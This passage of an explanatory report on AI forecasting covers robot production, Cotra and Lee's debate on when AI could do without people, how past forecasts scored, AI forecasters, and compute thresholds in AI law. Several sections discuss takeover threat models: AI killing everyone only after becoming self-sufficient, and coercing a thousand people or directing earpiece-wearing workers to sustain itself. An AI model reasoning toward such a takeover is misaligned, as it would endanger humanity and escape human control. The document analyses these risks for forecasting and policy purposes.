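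Limiting computing power has a much larger estimated effect. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, calculate that capping research on AI capabilities at 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. The ranking of these policies is probably more reliable than the estimated delays, since a mistake about how fast AI improves would affect all the estimates. But the cap would cause a shorter delay if experiments matter less than they assume, and so would waiting periods if AI contributes less to research.

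## Robots, factories and when machines could do without people

The AI Futures Model forecasts only as far as superintelligence, which is a level of mental ability. In the strongest sense of "singularity", machines also no longer need people, so a forecast has to cover mines, power stations, factories and robots too. Progress in these areas has been much slower than in software, and informed people disagree by decades about when machines could do without people.

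### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines AI systems as self-sufficient if they could keep copying themselves indefinitely after every human had died. This matters for takeover risk because an AI that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also be destroying itself.

Robots would first have to maintain the power stations and data centres, and eventually replace them. AI systems could at first improve their software so that more copies of them fit on the same chips. Once those gains ran out, they would need to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power supplies. Over longer periods they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect themselves against geomagnetic storms. Cotra expects this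 to require science and technology well beyond what people have now.

AI would also need enough robots already in place to do this work if people disappeared. Cotra thinks her test is more useful because it depends on deployment, which brings out a real disagreement about the future. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical obstacles would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities. The industry sells few regulated consumer products and already automates as much of its own work as it can, and AI companies could take over suppliers that moved too slowly.

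Even then, it might be hard to tell when AI had become self-sufficient. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people do odd jobs throughout the supply chain, and nobody knows how replaceable those people are.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

*Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) divides the approach to full automation into stages by asking what would happen to an industry's output if all the people left. Farming output would still fall by 100%, as it would have in the year 1000, because tractors cannot run a farm by themselves. Taking away the machines instead would probably cut yields by well over 90%. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other.

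An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines alone can produce something, however little. It reaches "parity" when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people. It reaches "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner only adds delay and expense. Cotra applies the three tests to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, chip plants, chipmaking equipment, power stations and everything else needed to build and run AI.

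| Stage | What would happen without people | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Output falls by less than 100% | By about spring 2028 | Before mid-2032 |
| Parity | Output falls less than it would without AI | Early 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Supremacy | Output rises | Within a year of parity | After mid-2032 |

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives the two parity dates, which are Cotra's medians. The other research dates come from her rough descriptions in April 2026, and the limits for production follow from the order of the stages.

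In April, Cotra thought AI was close to adequacy in research but had probably not reached it. She expected that if AI agents replaced every researcher, they would get stuck within weeks, but she allowed that tens of thousands of agents writing bad code might still advance the field a little over several years. Nobody is likely to notice when AI reaches adequacy, because no company would hand its research over to AI that could barely do it.

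Cotra's dates for parity in research and in production are only about two and a half years apart. The gap is short because, as Planned Obsolescence explains, she expects automated research to produce AI that learns new skills from far less data, including how to control robots, mine ore and make chips. After that, reaching parity in production would mostly require installing the AI in enough places and building enough machinery for it to operate.

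The Redwood Research article gives later medians of early 2031 for research parity and late 2034 for production parity. Its test for production parity is also harder than Cotra's because it includes everything relevant to winning a war. Both forecasts predate METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Cotra thinks points, on a naive reading, to much earlier dates than most outside researchers had projected. That evidence concerns research, so it supports an earlier date for production parity only if better AI learns physical work quickly.

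None of the six milestones is the same as self-sufficiency. Suppose an industry has 100 chips, 20 wear out each year, and it makes 70 new ones, so the stock grows by half. If everyone died, the machines would have to keep making at least 20 a year, or 29% of the old output, to stop the stock from shrinking. An industry that kept only 5% of its output would pass the test for adequacy and still die out. Parity doesn't guarantee survival either. Losing the people might cut output by 90% and losing the AI by 95%, but the 10% left without people would still be too little. So Cotra doesn't contradict herself by expecting parity in production by 2032 while being more cautious about self-sufficiency. In January 2026 she thought self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

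### Ten years or fifty

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in Asterisk magazine, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee give forecasts for self-sufficient AI that differ by about forty years. Lee, who has long covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, puts the chance of it within twenty years at less than 10%. His median is fifty years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it will never happen.

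Lee thinks it would take ten to twenty years to get from a working prototype of a humanlike robot to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones. His median forecast therefore puts the prototype roughly thirty to forty years away. He also said he would not be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. Most of the disagreement is therefore about robot bodies and how much a very capable AI could do with poor ones.

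### Hands, durability and repair

Companies already make humanoid robots by the thousand, but the robots aren't very useful. Lee blames the bodies, above all the hands. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just the right force to pick something up without crushing it. Dancing is easier for a robot than handling objects, even though it looks harder, because it depends mostly on predictable physics. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't yet have sensors that can record what a hand feels, so they can't collect the data to train a robot's sense of touch.

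Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their bodies, as she thinks self-driving cars were. She wants to know whether $100 million could buy one excellent robotic hand. If so, the problem is cost, which usually falls as production grows. Robots might also use other sensors to make up for poor touch, as some self-driving cars use lidar and radar because their cameras are worse than human eyes. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most jobs if people redesigned machines for them, such as by making knobs bigger.

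Some recent evidence supports Cotra. In the Epoch AI report *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) note that the company Physical Intelligence has achieved high-precision tasks with simple grippers. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil expects AI-controlled robots to be able to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed by 2027. Erdil is not an extreme optimist, since his median forecast for full automation is 2040. But folding laundry is much easier than repairing a chip-making machine, where a clumsy movement could ruin the equipment.

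Durability may be a bigger problem than dexterity. Lee describes a typical prototype as a machine that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades. If an elbow motor wears out every week, no company will find the robot worth buying. Lee thinks such practical problems help explain why Starship's delivery robots, which are simple wheeled boxes, are still not everywhere six years after he saw them working well.

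This is a strong argument about what companies will buy, but a weaker one about whether machines could keep running without people. If a robot works 100 hours a week and needs ten hours of repair by another robot, repairs take up a tenth of the fleet's labour. A business might reject that, but an automated industry could keep going as long as it could also make the spare parts. Lee himself says that an AI that needed only a thousand bodies could keep repairing or replacing robots that broke down weekly. The commercial argument still matters because the robots have to be in place before people disappear, and companies will install them only if they are profitable.

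Waymo's driverless taxis show how long it can take to solve the last rare problems. Lee says that Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, but that nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. He thinks the technology now basically works, but that it will still be years before most taxis are driverless, because building factories and getting regulatory approval take time. Waymo's history fits both Lee's view of timing and Cotra's view that the hard part was the software. Cotra expects future robots to learn from a much broader range of tasks than driving.

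### How fast robot numbers could grow

Cotra asked whether Lee would extrapolate production if robots were good enough and output doubled every year. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably as production grows, but did not think the same was true of repairability.

Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. At that rate, annual production would reach about 75 million in 2031. They put little trust in this extrapolation, because output can double quickly from a tiny base and most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. Four-legged robots are a better guide because they have real uses in inspection and security. Their output reached about 81,000 in 2025 after doubling every ten months.

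The report therefore looks at what would limit production if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. A new factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West, although converting a car plant can take less than a year. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Most components are plentiful, but precision gears called reducers, which let a small motor move a heavy limb, currently limit output to about 500,000 humanoids a year. Hands as complex as those on Tesla's Optimus robot could lower that limit by tripling the number of reducers each robot needs.

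Denain and Rivière then suppose that demand surges at the end of 2027 and estimate how many humanoids manufacturers could make per year by the end of 2030. The last column of the table extends their figures by assuming that output doubles every year afterwards and that no robot wears out.

| Annual output at the end of 2030 | Denain and Rivière's judgement | Fleet reaches 100 million |
|---|---|---|
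| 1.5 to 3 million | Clearly achievable | Mid-2035 to mid-2036 |
| 5 to 10 million | Plausible | Autumn 2033 to autumn 2034 |
| More than 15 million | Needs things to go unusually well | By early 2033 |

On these assumptions, reaching 100 million robots would take about five to eight and a half years from the surge in demand, and reaching a billion would take a little over three years more. That is somewhat faster than Lee's ten to twenty years. While output was growing this fast, even if every robot lasted only a year, the dates would move back by just one year, because the working fleet would still be half the total ever made. The most doubtful assumption is that robots will be good enough to cause a surge in demand at the end of 2027. If that takes until 2037, all the dates move back by about a decade, unless the industry is larger by then and can respond faster.

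These estimates assume that human managers and workers run the expansion. Robots that build robots and factories could speed it up greatly, but only after people had made a large number of capable ones. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) cites a study in which Damon Binder found that an economy with abundant robot labour could double the capacity of a minimal solar power system in weeks. If robot numbers doubled every month, a fleet of one million would grow to 100 million in less than seven months. But Binder's estimate covers only energy and assumes the robots already exist. An automated economy could grow only as fast as its slowest essential part, which might well be its chip plants.

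### Know-how in chip plants

Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity could need decades to restart the plants. Thousands of specialists in Taiwan know things nobody has written down, such as which settings prevent a particular fault in a particular machine.

Cotra answered that companies could train AI on this work before any catastrophe, because automating it would be profitable. Cotra added that AI may also become good enough at learning to work out the missing details from textbooks and experiments, doing the job badly at first and then improving. Lee wondered whether the profits would be so large, since a plant without staff might not make chips much faster and most routine tasks inside it are probably automated already. Collier and Cotra replied that the gain would come from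 building more plants. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make, and projects to bring production to the United States struggle to find trained workers. Lee agreed that companies would therefore try to automate the work.

If people disappeared, AI would have to rediscover any know-how it lacked before too many of its existing chips failed. Several years of trial and error might be quick enough, but the decades in Lee's example probably would not be. There is little public evidence on how close chip plants are to running without people. Lee says he doesn't know enough about the industry to have a strong view. Cotra's forecast depends heavily on how automated TSMC is, and she wants someone to find out.

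### Jobs scattered across the world

Lee points to work that is spread across more places than chipmaking, such as mining, logging, and climbing telephone poles or crawling under buildings to connect cables. A robot may do 99% of such a job, but someone has to be nearby for the rest. If the industry needs metal from a mine in Chile, a person has to be at that mine. Automating 99% of the work of 100 million people leaves the equivalent of one million full-time jobs, and the number of people needed would be higher because one person can't be in two places at once.

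Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do these jobs. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time from very broad training. She thinks physical work will follow the same pattern. Lee instead expects cheap specialised machines to do most of a job, while a person carries parts to them or unloads the driverless truck. He thinks companies would expand that arrangement because it is cheaper than buying a humanoid for the last 1% of the work.

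This is Lee's best argument, because it could hold even if robots had all the necessary abilities. It challenges Cotra's assumption that AI companies would automate their whole supply chain within a couple of years of being able to. A mine owner with reliable workers has little reason to replace the last few, even if AI companies would like their suppliers to do so. However, Lee counts the jobs in a whole modern civilisation, and AI would not need most of the food, clothing or timber that civilisation produces. Nobody seems to have worked out how much of the economy AI would need, and Collier doubted that anyone could easily separate that part from the rest.

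### A biological or microscopic route

AI might not need humanoid robots. Cotra can imagine superintelligent systems directing people and robots in laboratories to create tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. These machines might eventually run AI themselves and, like bacteria, reproduce within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. She finds it hard to justify a very low probability for this route.

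Lee doesn't rule it out, but he thinks it might require a new kind of technology that takes decades to develop. Aircraft outperform birds in many ways, but nobody knows how to build a machine that matches a bird's energy efficiency and lands on a branch. Nobody knows how to manufacture a finger that heals, either. Lee and Cotra's disagreement here is mostly about how quickly minds far better than ours could invent something radically new.

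Epoch AI argues that people have thought much harder about how capable AI will be than about how difficult particular inventions are. Fruit fly populations can double in days, which shows that physical things can multiply fast but is weak evidence about what AI could build. Epoch AI proposes estimating how long a given number of AI workers with given abilities would take to develop a specific technology. This kind of analysis has worked before. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Until someone does similar work for self-copying machines, any probability for this route is mostly a guess.

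### When AI needs only a few people

AI could become largely independent long before it was fully self-sufficient. Cotra suggests a weaker milestone in which a small group of people without special skills keeps the AI population running by wearing cameras and earpieces and following the AI's instructions. The AI would then need neither human experts nor robots that can do every task.

Lee agrees that this could be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, though he hopes people would refuse to do it. Cotra thinks thousands of people might be enough alongside millions of robots, but Lee would expect at least tens of millions in a society with few capable robots. Even with far more automation, he thinks scattered jobs would require many more than thousands of people.

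Businesses are already trying a small version of this arrangement. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. It calls them some of the best attempts so far to measure how much worse AI does at messy work than at tidy tasks. Running a café is far easier than running a chip supply chain, but both require directing people through unexpected problems.

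Cotra guesses that the current AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. She wants researchers to map the whole supply chain and track how that number changes. Lee would watch humanoid robots in particular, including their cost and how easy they are to repair. If robotics advanced quickly but companies still bought few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people remained hard to replace. Cotra would count specialised machines too, as long as they were taking over more of the work. She thinks the risk of a takeover depends greatly on whether AI needs a million people or a thousand, because it might be able to coerce a thousand people or find that many volunteers.

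## How past forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet tell whether Cotra or Lee is right about self-sufficient AI, but many older AI forecasts can now be checked. They contain large errors in both directions. The best-known early predictions of general AI gave dates that were too early, while most of the recent forecasts of particular AI abilities gave dates that were too late.

### Scoring a forecast

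The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes over a set of questions, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the research team that first identified superforecasters used the original version, which doubles every score by counting the errors for both "yes" and "no".

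Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens, 30% to one that doesn't, and 90% to another that doesn't. The penalties are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.81, and the average is 0.31. Someone who answered 50% every time would have done better, with an average of 0.25, because the one confident mistake outweighs the two good forecasts. A single question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because one in ten of the events that a good forecaster rates at 10% should happen.

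Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave even odds of HLMI by 2040 to 2050. More than a decade later, nobody can score their forecasts because those dates haven't arrived. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the same difficulty with forecasts of catastrophe, where feedback is slow and good stand-ins for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

The early years of a long forecast can be scored, but the scores are often a poor guide to the rest of it. Anna and Ben, the two invented forecasters, gave AGI a 5% and a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2031. If it hasn't arrived by then, Anna gets the better score, 0.0025 against 0.09. But that outcome is only about 1.4 times as likely on Anna's view as on Ben's (95% against 70%), so it is weak evidence for her view of 2050. AGI arriving by then is six times as likely on Ben's view as on Anna's,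 so it would be stronger evidence for his.

### The early record

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, but by 1985 they could not. Good's ultraintelligent machine did not appear in the twentieth century either. The latest date Henry Adams allowed for his straight line to infinity was 2025, which has passed.

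Ray Kurzweil's record is hard to grade. In 1999 he published more than a hundred predictions for 2009. He later judged 86% of them correct or essentially correct, but volunteers recruited by the researcher Stuart Armstrong judged only about 42% true or weakly true. The gap suggests that many of the predictions were too vague to score reliably. His best-known dates, 2029 for human-level AI and the mid-2040s for the singularity, have not yet arrived.

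In 2012 Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and experts' dates were similar to non-experts'. One explanation is that forecasters like to name a date soon enough to excite people but far enough away that they won't be embarrassed if it proves wrong.

The finding has limits, since most of the predictions fell outside that range. Collections of public statements also overrepresent people who expect AI soon, because those who think it is centuries away seldom publish a date. A history of people saying "twenty years" doesn't make the next such forecast wrong.

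Researchers did better when AI Impacts asked them about specific abilities in a 2016 survey. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their forecasts for 32 milestones and concluded that they had been "just right" overall. ChatGPT had by then surprised the media, but the survey's results suggest it should have surprised researchers far less.

Forecasts of AI test scores were already proving too low, though. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that when one set came due in 2022, the actual scores were far above almost everything the forecasters had thought likely. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament with prize money also underestimated test scores, but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

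### The 2022 tournament

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI outcomes that later occurred.

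| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Treating each result as a yes-or-no event gives Brier scores of 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, both much worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Any forecaster looks too cautious when judged only on events that happened, but these probabilities were very low. If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would occur, and the experts' about 1 in 500. They were not independent, because all four depended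 on better language models, so the tournament's participants made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones.

Both superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about some technologies. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did.

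Across all the questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue. The institute points out that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit such rules. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat trend extrapolation.

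The organisers had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range views to trust, but the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. A clearer test of views on AGI comes in 2030, when the institute will check whether Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

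### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected HLMI soon, to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median answers with what happened.

| Measure | Starting point given | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, small software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
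| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

This group's forecasts of test scores were accurate, except for Cybench, and slightly too optimistic about software repairs. Its largest error was in forecasting the companies' combined revenue. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure, but that explains only part of the error. Actual revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, and many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still far below the result.

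Respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 made slightly more accurate short-range forecasts than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is a more direct test than the 2022 tournament's because it compares short-range accuracy with predicted dates for general AI rather than with estimates of risk.

The broader LEAP panel's forecasts were less accurate. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most panellists expected. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also forecast 23% on a programming test, LiveCodeBench Pro, by the end of 2026. That was well above average, but AI reached 53% a year before that date. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion by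 July.

Todd concludes that over the previous eighteen months, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that what the leaders expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months. But he and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

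The scenario *AI 2027* did better than most forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that the scenario's measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the pace it described, so a year in the scenario took about eighteen months. By July they had raised the estimate to about 75%. If that pace continued, the events the scenario sets in 2027, in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence, would run from the summer of 2027 to the end of 2028.

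The forecasters assessed their own predictions, but they published the ones they got wrong. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, and scores for software repair were well below the prediction. Revenue was slightly higher than predicted in 2025 and much higher later. Todd notes that the scenario predicted annual revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year. The overall assessment also depends on measurements that can change. In February, AI's contribution to research seemed to be behind the scenario, but METR's November assessment put it ahead.

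### Mathematics

Forecasters were most dramatically wrong about mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, and their median answer was about 2054. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's Claude model. The next day, the community behind Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, certified it.

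The researchers' median forecast put the event thirty years away, but it happened in less than two. A median does not rule out early dates. But someone who gave even odds that the problem would be solved by 2054, and thought it equally likely to be solved in any year, would have given only about a 4% chance of success by November 2026.

The Riemann hypothesis is a Millennium Prize Problem, so its proof can be used to score forecasts from LEAP. Murphy and colleagues report that in 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) gives 81% for the most confident quarter of the experts and 30% for the least confident quarter. Given the proof, the squared-error penalties for these forecasts are 0.16, 0.04 and 0.49, respectively.

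The median expert's 60% looks respectable, but the same panel's 20% for 2030 gets a penalty of 0.64. The experts were more wrong about when AI would do it than about whether it could. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

The verdict would change under a different resolution rule. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires the AI to be "operating independently" and the solution to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. In mid-2026, the median forecast among its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Alpöge guided much of the work, so the proof may never meet the question's criteria, even though it is the kind of achievement most people would have had in mind.

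### Forecasts that came too early

Other forecasters have predicted much faster progress than occurred. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still train and employ radiologists. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. Waymo now carries passengers in driverless cars, but most taxis still have drivers.

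AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven well-publicised predictions. Of the five it had judged by September, only the prediction that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true. Besides Hinton's, the failures were Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Amodei's prediction that AI would soon write 90% of code.

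Five forecasts, only one of them successful, are too few to establish a success rate, and a site that collects the most attention-grabbing predictions will collect many extreme ones. The site also counts a forecast as a failure whether it comes true a few months late or is decades out. Altman's forecast is a borderline case. *AI 2027* predicted that AIs would function "more like employees" in 2025, and Lifland and Kokotajlo graded that passage as fairly accurate because coding agents were doing substantial work on their own. A strict reader could say that year's agents fell short because few companies treated them as staff.

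Still, most of the forecasts that proved too early were about machines replacing people in whole jobs, while most of those that proved too late were about test scores and well-defined problems. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's work, and self-driving cars have to handle rare events that no test contains. The main exception is revenue, since business spending on AI has grown much faster than even enthusiasts predicted.

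### Correcting today's dates

Recent forecasts were too slow, but the settled ones are a biased sample, so they don't by themselves justify moving every date for AGI earlier. A forecast of when something will happen can be settled as soon as it happens, so the earliest achievements are counted first. Suppose forecasters expect each of twenty achievements in ten years, and one arrives each year for twenty years. Nine come early, one comes on time and ten come late, so the forecasts are fair overall. But after five years, only five forecasts have been settled, and all of them gave dates that were too late, by seven years on average.

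The estimate of 2054 belongs to this type. If AI had made no progress in mathematics, nobody could have shown the estimate was too early until the 2050s. Todd's review has a milder version of the problem. By October he could see which forecasts for the end of 2026 AI had already beaten, but not which it would miss. The AI Digest survey avoids the problem because every question covered the same fixed period, and its errors were smaller and more mixed.

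Benchmarks also do not mark stages on the way to AGI. Epoch AI notes that Lifland and Ege Erdil's forecasts of general AI differ by decades mainly because they disagree about what benchmark scores mean, not about what future scores will be. Dwarkesh Patel wrote that models keep getting "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict", while becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict. If he is right, fast progress on tests can show that someone's forecast of test scores was wrong without counting against their forecast of AGI. The revenue figures are evidence against his view, but customers may be paying for tools that still need a person to work with them.

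Forecasters cannot use the size of the error in one forecast to correct another, even when that error is real. The researchers surveyed in 2024 expected the mathematical breakthrough to take about fifteen times as long as it did. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 24 years. Dividing that by fifteen gives a date in mid-2025, but HLMI had not arrived by then.

Todd says that he had corrected his mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards, so moving his dates earlier now because of his record in early 2025 would correct for the same mistakes twice. Other people have adjusted less. In May 2026 AI almost reached the time horizon that LEAP's experts were then predicting for the end of the year. The record justifies moving forecasts of software and mathematical ability earlier when they come from people who have not updated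 much, but it gives much less reason to move forecasts for robots or the replacement of whole occupations.

### AI systems as forecasters

People have also tried to forecast when AI will match top human forecasters. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger recall a podcast in which Nate Silver expected this to take 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI with human forecasters on a test called ForecastBench. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports LEAP forecasts published in February 2026 for when AI would beat the superforecasters' result on the test. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033.

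Five months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best came from the company Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap like the one observed about 41% of the time. This is consistent with equal accuracy but doesn't prove it. Being statistically indistinguishable is also a weaker result than the one LEAP's panellists had forecast.

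Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* because the superforecasters had answered only once, in July 2024, and largely alone, whereas they normally discuss questions and update their answers. Since then AI systems have answered different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty to compare them with the superforecasters. It acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

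Good Judgment also suspects that some systems mostly copy prediction markets. Half of the questions in each round of ForecastBench come from forecasting sites, and forecasters see the site's probability as it stood ten days before their answers are due. The answers from GPT-4.5, an older model, matched these probabilities almost perfectly.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested how much forecasters improve on the market price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than copying the price would have. After correcting for the number of tests, none did demonstrably better, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50, ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored 70.9. Parity between the best AI and the best people on these questions therefore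 means that both improved only slightly, if at all, on the price they were given.

Metaculus has professionals compete with AI systems every season, so its comparison doesn't rely on old human forecasts. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points a question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still ranked above every bot. These results are better evidence than ForecastBench that AI has caught up or nearly caught up, and they weaken Good Judgment's case, which cited earlier Metaculus contests that people had won by a large margin. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, withdrew his claim from a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters, though he now works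 with a company that builds AI forecasters.

Cowen's estimate has turned out much better than Silver's, at least for short-range questions. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) accepts that AI equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, but says researchers still need to learn how well this skill carries over to other kinds, such as what would happen if a certain party won an election. Dates for AGI are harder still, because there is no well-tested market price to start from and an AI's forecast for 2050 can't be scored any sooner than a person's.

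## What current laws and contracts assume about future AI

Legislators and companies have had to write rules for AI while forecasts shifted by years, both earlier and later. Few of these rules mention a date for AGI, but most assume something about how much computing power a dangerous model will need, how large its developer will be, or who will be able to tell when AI has reached a given stage. If the assumption is wrong, the rule can fail even if everyone obeys it.

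### Compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The main test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Since that is hard to check, the Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. This threshold does not rise when better models raise the standard set by the definition.

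California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations, according to the National Law Review. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

Compute was a sensible choice at the time. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its Act, and more pretraining compute reliably produced a more capable model. Developers also know roughly how much compute they will use before they start. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as published by Public.Law, requires any revision of SB 53's definitions to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to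 them, and whether outsiders can verify it.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 calculations to train, which is California's threshold. This undermined the link between training compute and ability. A forum thread, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), relays a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training. One participant, Vladimir Nesov, notes that Anthropic's strongest models may still be above the threshold. He had guessed that the company's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 calculations, but now thinks some were below the threshold. The disclosure also undermined the hope of outside verification, because if someone who follows the subject this closely could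 not tell which side of the threshold a model was on, few outsiders could.

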